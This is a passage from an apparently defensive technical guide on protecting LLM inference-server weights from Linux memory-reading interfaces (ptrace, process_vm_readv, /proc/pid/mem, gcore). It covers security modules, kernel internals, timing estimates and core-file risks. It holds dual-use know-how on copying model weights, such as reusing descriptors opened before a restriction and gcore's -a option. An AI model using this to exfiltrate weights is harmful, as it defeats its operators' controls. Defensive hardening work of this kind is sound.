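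A US defence hardening rule, *Amazon Linux 2023 must restrict usage of ptrace to descendant processes*, requires administrators to set ptrace_scope to 1, but it does not establish what value Amazon ships. The build options listed in AWS's *AL2023 Kernel Hardening* don't establish it either, because a settings file can change the value when the machine starts. On Amazon Linux and Google's Container-Optimized OS, an operator should check the value on the running machine.

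### SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock

Yama applies one rule to every process. Three other security modules can treat programs differently, and each can deny a read that Yama allows.

SELinux gives every process a label, and a policy lists what processes with one label may do to processes with another. An attach-level request needs the policy's ptrace permission, while a read-level request needs only permission to read files with the target's label. Administrators can also turn on deny_ptrace, which withdraws the ptrace permission broadly. *SELinuxDenyPtrace and security by default* (Corbet, 2012) reports a dispute among Fedora's developers over this option, and a participant in the 2026 discussion compared its effect to Yama's mode 2. Without deny_ptrace, SELinux may add little protection, because Fedora, CentOS, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux run ordinary user accounts under an "unconfined" label,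 which adds no ptrace protection between a user's processes. On Amazon Linux 2023, SELinux by default logs forbidden actions but does not block them, according to AWS's *SELinux*. Even with enforcement on, an API server and its workers normally inherit the same label from one launch command, so a policy can't treat them differently until someone gives them different labels.

AppArmor attaches a profile to a program, usually by the path of its file, and has been able to control ptrace on Ubuntu since version 14.04. A profile can have separate rules for reading and tracing, and can specify which other profiles each rule applies to. If both processes have profiles, both must allow the access. Docker's default profile permits tracing between processes that run under it, so it does not separate an API server from workers in the same container, though it does help keep the container's processes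 from accessing programs on the host. Since Ubuntu 16.10, administrators have also been able to stack profiles, and an action then needs permission from all of them. An operator could keep one profile around the whole container and add a stricter one for the API server, which would deny the server access to the workers even though it is their ancestor.

Landlock, available since Linux 5.13, lets a program restrict itself without help from an administrator. A process that does this enters a Landlock domain, which its children inherit. It can then inspect another process only if that process is in the same domain or one nested inside it. Unlike Yama, Landlock applies this rule at both the read level and the attach level. On an inference server, the API server can start its workers and then restrict itself before it accepts any requests. The workers are then outside its domain, and Landlock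 stops it from reading their memory. If it restricts itself before starting the workers, they inherit its domain and it can still read them.

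## Reading a running process: process_vm_readv and /proc/pid/mem

A caller that passes the ptrace access check can copy the target's memory with process_vm_readv or through the file /proc/pid/mem. Neither method stops the target. The main practical difference is that the kernel makes the check on every process_vm_readv call, but for /proc/pid/mem it does so only when the caller opens the file.

### Copying while the target runs

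The target keeps running, so it can change its memory during a copy. According to Linux man-pages, transfers by process_vm_readv are "not guaranteed to be atomic in any way". A large copy may therefore mix old and new data and may not match the target's memory at any single moment. The same is true of /proc/pid/mem, which copies one page at a time.

This limitation affects much of what an inference server holds in memory. A worker constantly rewrites its intermediate results, so a copy taken over several seconds would mix pieces from different requests. But a worker loads its weights at startup and only reads them while serving requests, so a copy of the weights comes out intact however long it takes, unless the server replaces them while running, for instance to load a new version of the model.

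The kernel finds the target's pages the same way for both interfaces. It looks up the mapping that contains the requested address, then follows the target's page tables to the physical page. If the page isn't in main memory, the kernel (as of Linux 6.19) brings it in, as it would if the target had accessed the address itself. A read can therefore reach weights that the kernel has swapped out to disk, or parts of a mapped model file that the target hasn't touched yet.

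The lookup fails for some mappings regardless of the caller's privileges. These include many device mappings and any "secret memory" the program has requested, which the kernel blocks from this kind of access. The device mappings matter for weights on a GPU and are covered in their own section below.

Neither interface sends the target a signal, so the worker's own logs won't show that another process has read its memory. An operator who wants a record of these reads has to get it from the kernel.

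### Finding addresses that exist

Both interfaces need an address to read from, and most of a process's virtual addresses are unmapped. On a common 64-bit x86 machine, a process can use 128 TiB of virtual addresses. A worker's 35 GB shard of the 70-billion-parameter model would fill about one four-thousandth of that range. Linux normally places mappings at different addresses each time a program starts, so an address from one run is of little use in the next.

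The file /proc/pid/maps solves this problem for debuggers and any other program that can read it. Each line gives the start and end address of one mapping, its permissions and its source. The file doesn't describe what a program keeps in its anonymous memory.

The list of mappings is also only a snapshot, because the target can add or remove mappings after the caller reads it. A later read of an address that is no longer mapped will fail or end early.

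Hiding the list would do little to protect the weights. The kernel requires only read-level permission to view it, so a caller with the attach-level permission needed to read memory can nearly always view it too.

### process_vm_readv

The call came from scientific computing, where a program often runs as many cooperating processes that exchange large messages. Christopher Yeoh of IBM proposed it in 2010 under the name Cross Memory Attach. His version copied a single range of addresses per call. Kernel developer Ingo Molnar suggested accepting a list of ranges instead, so that the kernel would have to find the target process and lock its memory map only once for several ranges. Molnar (2010), in *Cross Memory Attach*, also proposed names close to the present ones. Linux added the call in version 3.2.

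Molnar said the job was easier than comparable transfers between machines because "we are in a single trust domain". That describes the processes of one scientific program better than it describes an API server and its workers.

#### Local and remote ranges

The caller passes process_vm_readv the target's PID and two lists of address ranges, each range given as a starting address and a length. The remote list contains the ranges to read in the target, and the local list contains the ranges in the caller's own memory where the data should go. The flags argument is currently unused and must be 0.

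The kernel works through both lists in order, filling each local range before it starts on the next. The lengths in the two lists don't have to match. In the manual's example, the caller reads a single 20-byte range from the target, and the kernel puts the first 10 bytes in one buffer and the last 10 in another.

The caller of process_vm_readv identifies its target by PID alone and doesn't open any file. Restrictions on the /proc directory therefore don't affect the call, though they can hide the list of mappings and block /proc/pid/mem.

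#### What happens during a call

On every process_vm_readv call, the kernel reads the two lists, finds the target and makes the attach-level check with the caller's real credentials. If an operator raises ptrace_scope between two calls, the kernel applies the new value to the second.

After the check, the kernel copies the data in batches, as its source file *linux/mm/process_vm_access.c* shows. For each batch, it pins a group of the target's pages so that they can't be freed during the copy, copies their contents into the caller's buffer, and releases the pages. The kernel sets aside at most two pages of its own memory for the list of page pointers, which limits a batch to 1,024 pages, or 4 MiB of data, on a machine with 4 KiB pages. Copying one 35 GB shard would take about 8,300 batches.

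The kernel copies the data directly between the two address spaces without an intermediate kernel buffer, so it copies each byte only once. The manual describes this as data moving "without passing through kernel space".

#### Limits and partial reads

Each list can have at most IOV_MAX entries, which is 1,024 on Linux. A single call can transfer just under 2 GiB at most, because the kernel reads in the local list with the same size-capped routine that it uses for ordinary file reads into several buffers. Copying a 35 GB shard could take as few as 17 calls, so an operator who audits process_vm_readv should not wait for a large number of calls before treating them as suspicious.

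A process_vm_readv call can also return fewer bytes than requested. The kernel checks the counts and the local list before copying anything, but it checks each part of the target's memory only just before reading it. If it reaches an unmapped address, it stops and returns the number of bytes copied so far, or an error if it has copied nothing.

A partial read can end in the middle of a range, although according to the manual it always ends between two list entries. The kernel code counts every byte it has copied, including bytes from a range it couldn't finish. If a range starts in valid memory and runs past the end of a mapping, the call can therefore return the valid part.

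### /proc/pid/mem

`/proc/pid/mem` presents the target's address space as a file. Offsets in the file are virtual addresses, so a program seeks to the address it wants and reads from there with the same system calls it would use on an ordinary file.

In the Linux 6.18 source, opening /proc/pid/mem triggers the attach-level check with the caller's filesystem credentials. If the caller passes, the kernel stores a reference to the target's address space in the open file. Later reads use that reference without repeating the check.

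Ordinary file permissions also apply to /proc/pid/mem and allow only the file's owner to open it. A monitoring program that runs under its own account with CAP_SYS_PTRACE as its only capability can therefore pass the ptrace access check and still fail to open a worker's file. It could read the same memory with process_vm_readv, which doesn't use a file. Root rarely has this problem because it normally has another capability that overrides file permissions.

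For each read of /proc/pid/mem, the kernel allocates a one-page buffer. It copies up to one page from the target into the buffer, then from the buffer to the caller, and repeats this until it has read everything requested or reaches an address it can't read. A shard would take 8.5 million rounds, one for each page. Because every byte is copied twice, /proc/pid/mem should be slower than process_vm_readv for large reads, though the throughput measurements below don't include /proc/pid/mem.

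The two interfaces also return different errors when they deny access. A caller that fails the check gets EPERM ("operation not permitted") from process_vm_readv, but EACCES ("permission denied") when it tries to open /proc/pid/mem. An audit rule that matches only one of these codes will miss denied attempts through the other interface.

### Files opened before a restriction

When a process opens a file, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a number that the process uses for all operations on that file. A descriptor for /proc/pid/mem stays valid even if the conditions for opening the file no longer hold.

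Suppose a maintenance script opens a worker's /proc/pid/mem while ptrace_scope is 0, and the operator then raises the setting to 2. Because the script has no capabilities, the kernel now denies its process_vm_readv calls and any new attempt to open the file, but the descriptor it already holds still works.

| Change after the caller gained access | Next process_vm_readv call | Read from a file that is already open |
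|---|---|---|
| The operator raises ptrace_scope to 2 | Denied unless the caller has CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Works |
| The worker makes itself non-dumpable | Denied unless the caller has CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Works |
| The caller enters a Landlock domain that excludes the worker | Denied | Works |
| The worker replaces itself with a new program | Checked against the new program | Returns no data once no process uses the old address space |
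| The worker exits | Fails because the process no longer exists | Returns no data once no process uses the old address space |

In a comment near the top of the same source file, the kernel's developers warn that permission checks in /proc should happen "during each system call not at open time". In their example, a caller opens a file in /proc for an ordinary process, and that process then starts a program with root's powers. If the open file gave access to whatever program the process was running, the caller could read the privileged program's memory.

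The stored reference prevents this because it points to the old address space, which the kernel discards when the process starts the new program. The reference keeps the kernel's record of the address space from being freed, but not the memory itself. Once no process uses the old address space, a read returns zero bytes.

However, this only helps when the address space changes. A worker that calls prctl to become non-dumpable keeps its address space, and so do workers that are already running when an operator changes a system-wide setting.

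Child processes inherit their parent's descriptors unless the parent has arranged otherwise, and a process can also send a descriptor to another over a local socket. Some container supervisors routinely pass descriptors for /proc/pid/mem between processes. The recipient can then read the target's memory even if it would have failed the check itself.

Operators should put restrictions in place before the workers load any weights. If an operator tightens them on a running machine, restarting the workers gives them new address spaces and makes all the old descriptors useless. If a restart would be too disruptive, root can check the links in each process's /proc/pid/fd for references to a worker's memory file. Likewise, an API server that restricts itself with Landlock should do so before its first request.

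### Page permissions and FOLL_FORCE

Traditionally, access through /proc/pid/mem ignores the permissions of the target's mappings. The kernel looks up the pages with an internal flag, FOLL_FORCE, that overrides those permissions.

FOLL_FORCE exists mainly for debuggers, which have to change an instruction in the target's code to set a breakpoint. A program's code is normally read-only, but the flag lets the debugger write to it anyway.

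Attackers can use the same override. Linux restricted writes to /proc/pid/mem until version 2.6.39, when the developers lifted the restriction and described such writes as no longer a security hazard. Ratiu (2024), in *proc: restrict /proc/pid/mem*, calls this "famous last words" and points to later exploits, including one that planted a payload in a running process. Writes through process_vm_writev, the counterpart of process_vm_readv, respect page permissions.

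FOLL_FORCE makes much less difference for reads. It has an effect only if the target's mapping is not readable, and a worker's weights are normally in readable memory because the worker has to read them. The flag could matter only if a server keeps a spare copy of its weights in main memory and marks the copy unreadable while it isn't needed. process_vm_readv couldn't read that copy because it doesn't use the flag, but /proc/pid/mem could under the kernel's default setting.

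#### The proposal to restrict opening the file

Torvalds tried removing the override altogether in 2017 because GDB seemed to use the file mainly for regular reads, which don't need the flag. Other programs did need it, so the developers had to reverse the change, as Torvalds recalled in July 2024.

In June 2024, Adrian Ratiu of Collabora proposed a more flexible approach, based on an earlier patch by Mike Frysinger of the Chromium project. Its four settings covered opening /proc/pid/mem for reading, opening it for writing, writing to it once open, and using FOLL_FORCE. An administrator could limit each of these to processes that were tracing the target, or block it for everyone.

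The setting relevant to weights was proc_mem.restrict_open_read, which controlled reading. Setting it to "all" would have prevented every user, including root, from opening a worker's memory file for reading. The kernel would also have logged each denied attempt with the names and PIDs of the worker and the process that tried to open the file.

Ratiu argued that existing tools weren't enough to restrict access to /proc/pid/mem. Seccomp, which filters a process's system calls, can't check file paths, so it can't block opening this file while allowing others. Administrators can't change the file's permissions either, because the kernel no longer allows it. SELinux can restrict access, but Ratiu wanted a second barrier in case one failed.

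Christian Brauner, who maintains this part of the kernel, had doubts about having so many settings but included them in the changes for Linux 6.11. Torvalds refused them on July 15. In *vfs procfs*, Torvalds (2024) agreed that FOLL_FORCE was "unquestionably problematic" but called the patch ugly and its conditions a rat's nest. He asked for one simple option that would turn the override off or require actual tracing. He objected to the code's complexity and didn't argue against letting administrators restrict reading, but he rejected that part of the proposal along with the rest.

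The rejected setting didn't apply to process_vm_readv, so a caller denied access to /proc/pid/mem could have used that system call instead.

#### The setting that Linux adopted

Ratiu returned with a single setting, proc_mem.force_override. Torvalds approved it on July 23 as "much simpler", and Brauner accepted it on August 2. The setting has been in the standard kernel since version 6.12, and some distributors have added it to older versions.

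| Value | When /proc/pid/mem ignores page permissions |
|---|---|
| always | For any caller that has opened the file |
| ptrace | Only while the caller is tracing the target |
| never | Never |

The kernel's default is "always", since a stricter value can break GDB and some other programs. Someone building a kernel can choose a different default, and an administrator can override it with a boot parameter. Changing the value later takes a reboot, because the kernel locks it after startup. If an administrator misspells the value, the kernel uses the built-in default without printing a warning.

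Ratiu describes the setting as a way to block forced writes. The code also drops the override for reads, but even "never" has no effect on reads of readable memory. The setting is worthwhile because it makes it harder for an attacker to tamper with a worker's code through this file, but it does not stop a caller that has passed the access check from reading the weights.

### How fast process_vm_readv copies

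The best measurements come from research on message passing between processes. They use MPI, a standard interface that scientific programs use to exchange messages.

Yeoh tested the original 2010 version on a 64-processor IBM Power6 machine against Open MPI's existing method, in which the sender copied each message into shared memory and the receiver copied it out. Both tests below come from the HPC Challenge benchmark suite. In the ping-pong test, two processes send a message back and forth. In the ring test, all processes exchange messages with their neighbours at the same time.

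| Test | Method | 4 processes | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-pong, MB/s | Shared memory | 2,028 | 1,938 | 1,928 | 1,882 |
| Ping-pong, MB/s | Cross Memory Attach | 7,424 | 7,510 | 7,598 | 7,708 |
| Ring, MB/s | Shared memory | 1,235 | 935 | 622 | 419 |
| Ring, MB/s | Cross Memory Attach | 4,741 | 3,769 | 1,977 | 703 |

In the ping-pong test, the new method was about four times as fast. Avoiding one of two copies would suggest only about a twofold gain, so something else must have contributed. The gain also varied widely between benchmarks, and in another suite's ping-pong test the same patch improved performance by only about 30 percent.

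The ring figures are rates per process, and they fall as the number of processes grows. Four processes at 4,741 MB/s move about 19 GB/s in total, and 32 processes at 703 MB/s move about 22 GB/s. The processes were probably competing for the machine's memory bandwidth.

To check the results, Yeoh also ran KNEM, a separate kernel module that does a similar single copy. According to a later message in the same discussion, KNEM reached 3,362 MB/s in the ring test with four processes and 681 MB/s with 32. These speeds are of the same order as the original results.

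In *Advancing MPI Libraries to the Many-core Era*, Chakraborty, Bayatpour and colleagues (2017) measured how long messages of 1 KB to 4 MB took to transfer with different numbers of processes reading at once on one machine. Adding processes did not slow the transfers when each read from a different partner, but transfers became more than 100 times slower when they all read from the same process, even if each read a different part of its memory.

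The researchers repeated the second pattern on three kinds of processor and found slowdowns ranging from more than 40 times to more than 250 times. They concluded that the readers contend with each other for access to the target process. This fits the kernel's design, in which every reader locks the target's memory map for each batch of pages. The slowdown doesn't protect an inference server, because a single reader doesn't trigger it.

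### How long 140 GB would take

These rates allow a rough estimate for the example model, whose 140 GB of weights are divided among four workers.

| Assumed rate | Where the rate comes from | One 35 GB shard | All 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 GB/s | Ring test, 32 processes | 50 seconds | 3 minutes 19 seconds |
| 4.7 GB/s | Ring test, 4 processes | 7 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 7.4 GB/s | Ping-pong test, 4 processes | 5 seconds | 19 seconds |

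The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- All the weights are in the computer's main memory, in mappings that the caller can read. On a GPU server this is often false.
- One caller reads the four workers one after another.
- The caller has somewhere to put 140 GB at the speed at which it reads.
- A modern server copies at about the speed of the 2010 machine.

The last assumption could be wrong in either direction. Benchmark messages are small enough that the processor may keep them in its small, fast cache, while most of a 35 GB shard has to come from main memory. But modern servers have much more memory bandwidth. Boyle (2025), in a discussion on the MPICH mailing list, gives a peak of 76 GB/s for one Xeon processor and notes that it takes several cores to reach it. A copy both reads and writes each byte, so that processor could copy at most about 38 GB/s, or 140 GB in just under 4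 seconds, and a single reader would take longer.

Getting the data off the machine would usually take longer than reading it. Sending 140 GB takes at least 1 minute 52 seconds over a 10 gigabit-per-second network connection, and almost 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. These times don't include turning the raw memory back into a usable model.

Even if the estimate is several times too high or too low, someone who responds to an alert will probably arrive after the read has finished, so the operator has to deny access in advance. An alert may still come in time to interrupt the transfer off the machine, particularly if the operator limits the server's outbound bandwidth.

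## Stopping a process to read it: ptrace attach and gcore

With ptrace, a caller can read memory only from a thread that it has attached to and stopped. The gcore command uses ptrace to stop a whole process, copies its memory into a core file, and lets it continue. On an inference server, the pause can delay every request in progress, and the core file can contain an unencrypted copy of the weights.

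### Attaching, step by step

A ptrace read takes five steps, according to Linux man-pages:

1. The caller requests an attachment with the PTRACE_ATTACH operation. The kernel makes the attach-level check with the caller's real credentials and, if the caller passes, sends the target thread SIGSTOP. (A signal is a short notification to a process or thread, and SIGSTOP tells it to stop.)
2. The thread stops, though not necessarily before the attach request returns.
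3. The caller waits for the kernel to report the stop. If a different signal arrives first, a debugger normally passes it on and keeps waiting for SIGSTOP, which it then discards.
4. The caller reads the thread's registers or memory.
5. The caller detaches, and the thread continues from where it stopped.

If the debugger dies before detaching, the kernel normally detaches the thread and resumes it, so the worker doesn't usually stay frozen.

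Ptrace attaches to individual threads, so attaching to one of a GPU worker's many threads leaves the others running. Because the threads share one address space, a caller needs to stop only one of them to read all the memory that ptrace can reach. Debuggers usually stop every thread anyway, so that the data doesn't change while they examine it.

A thread can have only one tracer at a time. If it already has one, a second attach request fails with EPERM, the same error that a caller without permission gets. Another process with permission can still read the memory through process_vm_readv or /proc/pid/mem, because neither requires an attachment.

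Since Linux 3.4, a caller can also attach with PTRACE_SEIZE, which requires the same permission as PTRACE_ATTACH but doesn't stop the thread. The caller can stop it later with PTRACE_INTERRUPT, which sends no signal. This avoids a flaw in PTRACE_ATTACH, which stops the thread by sending SIGSTOP. If another program sends its own SIGSTOP during the attachment, the caller may discard the wrong one and leave the thread running when it should have stopped. With PTRACE_SEIZE, the caller must still stop the thread before reading from it with ptrace.

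### One word per call

The ptrace operation for reading memory, PTRACE_PEEKDATA, returns one word per call, which is 8 bytes on a 64-bit machine. Reading 140 GB of weights this way would take 17.5 billion calls. Assuming a round figure of one microsecond per call, the copy would take almost five hours, and each of the four workers would have at least one thread stopped for about 73 minutes.

Debuggers therefore use ptrace to control a program and another interface to read its memory in bulk. GDB uses /proc/pid/mem for these reads, and Alves (2024) gives several reasons besides speed in a comment in GDB's source file *gdb/linux-nat.c*. One is a race that affects process_vm_readv. If the target calls exec just before a read, its PID stays the same but its address space is replaced, so the debugger may get data from the wrong program. GDB avoids this by opening /proc/pid/mem while the target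 is stopped and keeping it open, since the open file stays tied to the original address space.

GDB still falls back on ptrace if it can't write to /proc/pid/mem, which Alves expects only on very old kernels such as the one in RHEL 6. Andreas reports in *inf-ptrace* that large writes through ptrace could take hours because GDB used to copy all the remaining data to a temporary buffer before transferring each word.

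### What gcore does

GNU's gcore command is a short shell script that runs GDB. It goes through the PIDs the user lists one at a time. For each, it starts GDB, which attaches to the process, writes a core file, and detaches.

gcore attaches with ptrace, so it has to pass the attach-level check. Yama's mode 1 usually stops an ordinary user from running it successfully, even from the terminal that launched the server. The shell in that terminal is an ancestor of the workers, but the process that attaches is the GDB process gcore starts, which is not an ancestor. This restriction doesn't apply to root, or to any user in mode 0.

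According to *How to Produce a Core File from Your Program*, part of the manual for AMD's edition of GDB, the debugger stops all the target's threads while it writes the core file. The threads can't change memory during the write, so the file is a consistent snapshot.

GDB first collects the registers and other process details. It then lists the mappings, leaves some out, and copies the rest in pieces of up to 1 MiB, as GDB's source code shows. One 35 GB shard would take about 33,000 such reads, compared with 4.4 billion through PTRACE_PEEKDATA. GDB also skips any 4 KiB block that contains only zeros, so on most filesystems the file may take up less disk space than its listed size. This saves little space on weights, since 4 KiB holds 2,048 of them at 2 bytes each and a trained model rarely has that many zeros in a row.

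GDB sometimes keeps the core file after a failed copy. If it can't read part of a mapping, or the disk fills up, it prints a warning, abandons that mapping and goes on to the next. It then keeps the file and reports it as saved. An operator who sees such warnings should therefore look for a partial core file, which may still contain many gigabytes of weights.

### Which mappings go into the core file

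Each process has a setting, /proc/pid/coredump_filter, that controls which kinds of mapping the kernel includes in a core file. GDB follows it by default. Each bit of its value stands for one kind of mapping (Linux man-pages, *core(5)*, 2026). In the table, "private" means that only the process itself sees its changes to the memory, and "shared" means that other processes with the same mapping see them too.

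| Bit | Kind of mapping | Included by default | Example on an inference server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anonymous, private | Yes | Heap, stacks, and weights that the worker has copied into its own memory |
| 1 | Anonymous, shared | Yes | Some of the memory that processes use to exchange data |
| 2 | File-backed, private | No | A model file mapped as private |
| 3 | File-backed, shared | No | A model file mapped as shared |
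| 4 | Headers of program and library files | Usually | Information that helps a debugger identify the code |
| 5 | Huge pages, private | Yes | Large buffers in pages bigger than 4 KiB |
| 6 | Huge pages, shared | No | The same, shared between processes |
| 7 and 8 | DAX pages, private and shared | No | Files on storage that the processor can address directly |

With the default setting, a core file includes the weights if the worker read them into anonymous memory, but usually not if it mapped the model file directly. The kernel excludes memory-mapped device pages under every setting. GPU core dumps are a separate feature, covered in the next section.

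GDB can't always tell which kind a mapping is. Sergio Durigan Junior, who added support for the filter, explains why in *Memory mappings, core dumps, GDB and Linux*, written under the name sergiodj. GDB has to work from the text of /proc/pid/smaps, a more detailed version of the list of mappings, while the kernel can check its own records. A private file mapping can also count as both file-backed and anonymous, because the kernel makes an anonymous copy of any page that the process changes. If a worker maps its model file as private and then modifies a single weight, its core file could therefore include the whole mapping.

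A child process inherits the filter from its parent and keeps it when it starts a new program, so an operator can set it once in the server's launch script and it will apply to the API server, engine core and workers. However, bit 0 covers the heap and stacks as well as the weights, so turning it off leaves little that would help anyone debug a crash.

#### Memory marked MADV_DONTDUMP

A program can exclude a range of its memory from core files by calling madvise with MADV_DONTDUMP. A server could mark only the memory that holds weights, so that a core file would still include the stacks and other data that engineers need. The server's own code, or a library it uses, has to make this call.

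Red Hat's edition of GDB included every mapping in its dumps until a 2015 change made it follow the filter and skip memory marked VM_DONTDUMP. Red Hat described the purpose as data security. Lopez (2017), in *GDB no longer dumps memory regions marked with the VM_DONTDUMP flag*, objected that users could tell GDB to ignore the filter but had no way to include marked memory. In April 2018, Red Hat shipped a setting for this, dump-excluded-mappings, which is off by default.

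The person running GDB controls this setting, so MADV_DONTDUMP doesn't stop them from deliberately copying the weights. The same is true of the filter. Both are still worth using against accidental copies, such as a crash file or a core file an engineer makes to investigate a fault.

gcore's -a option turns dump-excluded-mappings on and use-coredump-filter off. GDB's *gcore man* describes this as dumping all memory mappings, but according to AMD's manual, turning use-coredump-filter off makes GDB use the kernel's default selection instead of the process's own. That default omits most file-backed mappings. With -a, gcore would therefore capture weights in anonymous memory even if the operator had excluded them in both ways, but it would normally still omit a model file that the worker had mapped directly.

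### Core files after a crash

The kernel itself writes a core file when certain signals kill a process, for example after an invalid memory access. This requires no ptrace access check, because no other process requests access to the memory.

| | Core file from the kernel | Core file from gcore |
|---|---|---|
| When | A signal kills the process | Someone runs the command |
| Permission | Depends on the process's dumpable value and the system's settings | The caller must pass the attach-level check |
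| Process afterwards | Ends | Continues |
| Core size limit | Applies to ordinary files | Does not apply |
| Default location | The process's working directory, or a program that collects core files | The caller's working directory |

Operators usually turn off core files by setting the core size limit, RLIMIT_CORE, to 0 for the server. The limit doesn't affect gcore, because GDB writes an ordinary file. The kernel also doesn't apply the limit when it passes the core file to a collecting program, and what is kept then depends on that program.

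Many Linux systems send core dumps to a program called systemd-coredump, which typically stores them as compressed files in /var/lib/systemd/coredump, according to Linux man-pages. The kernel runs such programs as root on the host, outside any container. If a worker crashes in a container on one of these systems, its memory goes to the program on the host, and the operator has to look for the core file there.

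A crash can therefore put weights on disk without an attacker or an engineer doing anything. A worker that crashes repeatedly may leave several copies, unless the program that collects the core dumps limits how much it stores.

### What a pause does to a running server

In the example of a 70-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, each worker has part of every layer, and the workers have to combine their results before they can go on to the next layer. If gcore stops one worker to copy its memory, that worker's GPU can finish the work it already has, but the stopped process can't give it more. The other three workers are soon held up, and all requests that the four are processing stall.

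The API server is a separate process, so it keeps running while the worker is stopped. It can accept new requests and may pass a simple health check, but it can't return new tokens. Users see answers stop partway through. The worker resumes with its memory and registers unchanged, and the answers can continue if nothing has timed out.

Clocks keep running during the pause, so timeouts are the main risk. The other workers may time out waiting for the stopped one, the engine core may mark a worker as failed, and users' programs may close their connections. Timeout lengths vary between servers and configurations. A 20-second pause does no lasting harm if the shortest timeout is a minute, but a two-minute pause could make the server drop its requests or shut down, and restarting it means loading all 140 GB again. An operator who needs a core file from a production server should first send new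 requests elsewhere and let the current ones finish.

A supervising program may also kill and restart a worker that has stopped responding. It would use SIGKILL, which works even on a process that a debugger has stopped. GDB could then leave a partial core file.

Even a very short pause can affect a program, because the SIGSTOP that a debugger sends and then discards may interrupt a system call, which then returns the error EINTR even though the program received no signal. Linux man-pages lists epoll_wait, which many network servers use to wait for activity, among the affected calls (as of Linux 3.2.9). A well-written program makes the call again, as the one in the manual's example does, but a program that doesn't expect the error may behave in unintended ways.

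If one worker stops without explanation and the others wait for it, that is a reason to check whether someone has attached a debugger. But a caller can also copy weights intact without pausing the worker, so steady response times don't rule out a memory read.

### Estimated pause and disk space

The length of the pause depends mainly on how fast GDB can write the core file. Like the earlier estimate, the table assumes that all the weights are in host memory. It also assumes that they are in anonymous mappings.

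| Assumed write speed | One worker, 35 GB | All four workers, 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GB/s | 1 minute 10 seconds | 4 minutes 40 seconds |
| 2 GB/s | 18 seconds | 1 minute 10 seconds |
| 5 GB/s | 7 seconds | 28 seconds |

These times cover only writing. GDB reads each piece before writing it, so the reading time adds to the pause. At 4.7 GB/s, the middle rate in the earlier estimate for process_vm_readv, reading adds about 7 seconds per worker. With a write speed of 2 GB/s, each worker would stop for about 25 seconds, and the four pauses would total about 1 minute 40 seconds. The server could make a little progress between pauses, while the script closes GDB and restarts it for the next worker.

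The real pause could be shorter if the machine has enough free memory to hold the data before it goes to disk, or much longer on slow network storage.

The four core files need at least 140 GB of disk space, plus room for the rest of the memory that GDB copies from each worker. If they fill a disk that the server also uses for logs or temporary files, the server may fail after the workers have resumed.

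### The core file as a new copy

Any weights in a core file are unencrypted, like the memory they came from, and the file may also contain prompts, answers and access tokens. Full-disk encryption doesn't hide this data from a user or program on the running machine.

The ptrace access check doesn't apply to a core file, so making a worker non-dumpable or raising ptrace_scope after someone has created the file doesn't protect the copy of memory in it. Only ordinary file protections do, including those on the directory.

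An administrator on Red Hat's customer forum reports in *Managing Core Dumps (user space)* that the kernel makes the core files it writes readable only by the owner of the crashed process. The administrator considered this reasonable for sensitive data but wanted a way around it, because the engineers who analysed crashes logged in under their own accounts. On an inference server, loosening those permissions would let those engineers read any weights in the files.

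A file created by gcore may be less protected than the memory it copies. The file belongs to whoever ran the command, and GDB's code for creating it doesn't specify permissions. According to guidance from the Software Engineering Institute, Linux then normally lets everyone read and write the new file, except where the caller's umask removes those permissions. A common umask value, 022, removes only write access for other users. If root runs gcore with that value in a directory that everyone can enter, any account on the machine can probably read the file, including accounts that the kernel would never let read the worker's memory.

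MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for core files that unauthorised people can reach, including core files in archives and in transit. A backup program may copy a core file to another machine, or an engineer may attach it to a support request, and deleting the original leaves those copies in place. An operator should therefore keep core files in a directory that only root can enter, exclude that directory from backups, and delete the files once the investigation is over.

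## What these interfaces reach when the weights are on a GPU

The estimates so far assume that all the weights are in host memory, the computer's main memory. On a GPU server, they are usually in device memory, which is on the GPU, and the four interfaces normally can't read them there. An operator can't rely on this alone to protect the weights, because copies often remain in host memory and the GPU driver can move device memory back to the host.

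### Why device memory is out of reach

The four interfaces find memory through the worker's CPU page tables, but a separate GPU has its own page tables. When a worker allocates GPU memory through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, it receives an address that it can pass to the GPU. The CPU page tables normally have no entry for that address, so reading it through process_vm_readv or /proc/pid/mem returns an error.

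CRIU, an open-source tool that saves a running process to files and restores it later, has the same limitation. According to CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing*, GPU state is outside the normal process address space, so the tool needs a separate plugin for each GPU vendor.

The weights may still be in host memory too, because they usually pass through it on their way to the GPU. *How we cut inference cold start to seconds with GPU memory checkpointing*, from the image-editing company Photoroom, reports that downloading a 55 GB model takes about a minute and moving it to the GPU takes a second or two. During the download, a caller may be able to read whatever has arrived. Some servers free their loading buffers afterwards, but others keep them. If a server maps the model file directly, the file stays readable through the worker for as long as the mapping exists. When a model is too big for the GPU,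 some servers keep a few layers in host memory permanently, and a caller can read those as if the machine had no GPU.

### How device mappings answer a read

A driver can map part of a GPU's memory into a process's address space. The CPU accesses GPU memory through a window on the PCI bus. In *gpu*, Fernandes (2026) proposes code for such access in Nova, a newer open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs.

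The process_vm_readv call often fails on these mappings. The kernel keeps a record for every page of main memory and needs that record to pin the page during a copy, but device memory often has no such records. The source code in *process vm access* shows that the call has no other way to read a page.

If a page has no record, /proc/pid/mem uses a second method. The kernel calls the driver's access function for that mapping, if the driver supplied one, according to *selftests/mm*, a proposed set of kernel tests (van Riel, 2026). Reads through ptrace use the same kernel routine. Whether either interface can read mapped device memory this way therefore depends on the driver.

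Intel's GPU driver supplies an access function. In Wilson's *Commit 9f909e21*, this function finds the GPU buffer behind the requested address, maps it into the kernel and copies the requested bytes. A code comment describes the function as "primarily for debugging".

NVIDIA's open driver handles most of its device mappings in nv-mmap.c. It is safest to assume that a caller can use /proc/pid/mem to read any device memory mapped there, because the driver needs only one short function to allow it. This matters little for most weights, because only the GPU uses them during inference and a server has no reason to map them for the CPU.

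### Managed memory and shared address spaces

CUDA programs can also allocate managed memory, often called unified memory. The same address then works on both the CPU and the GPU, and the driver moves pages between them as needed.

In version 555 of NVIDIA's open driver, *uvm.c* has no access function for managed memory, but it does have a fault handler, which the kernel calls when the CPU needs a page that isn't currently available to it. The driver also sets up the mappings for managed memory to hold pages that have ordinary kernel records.

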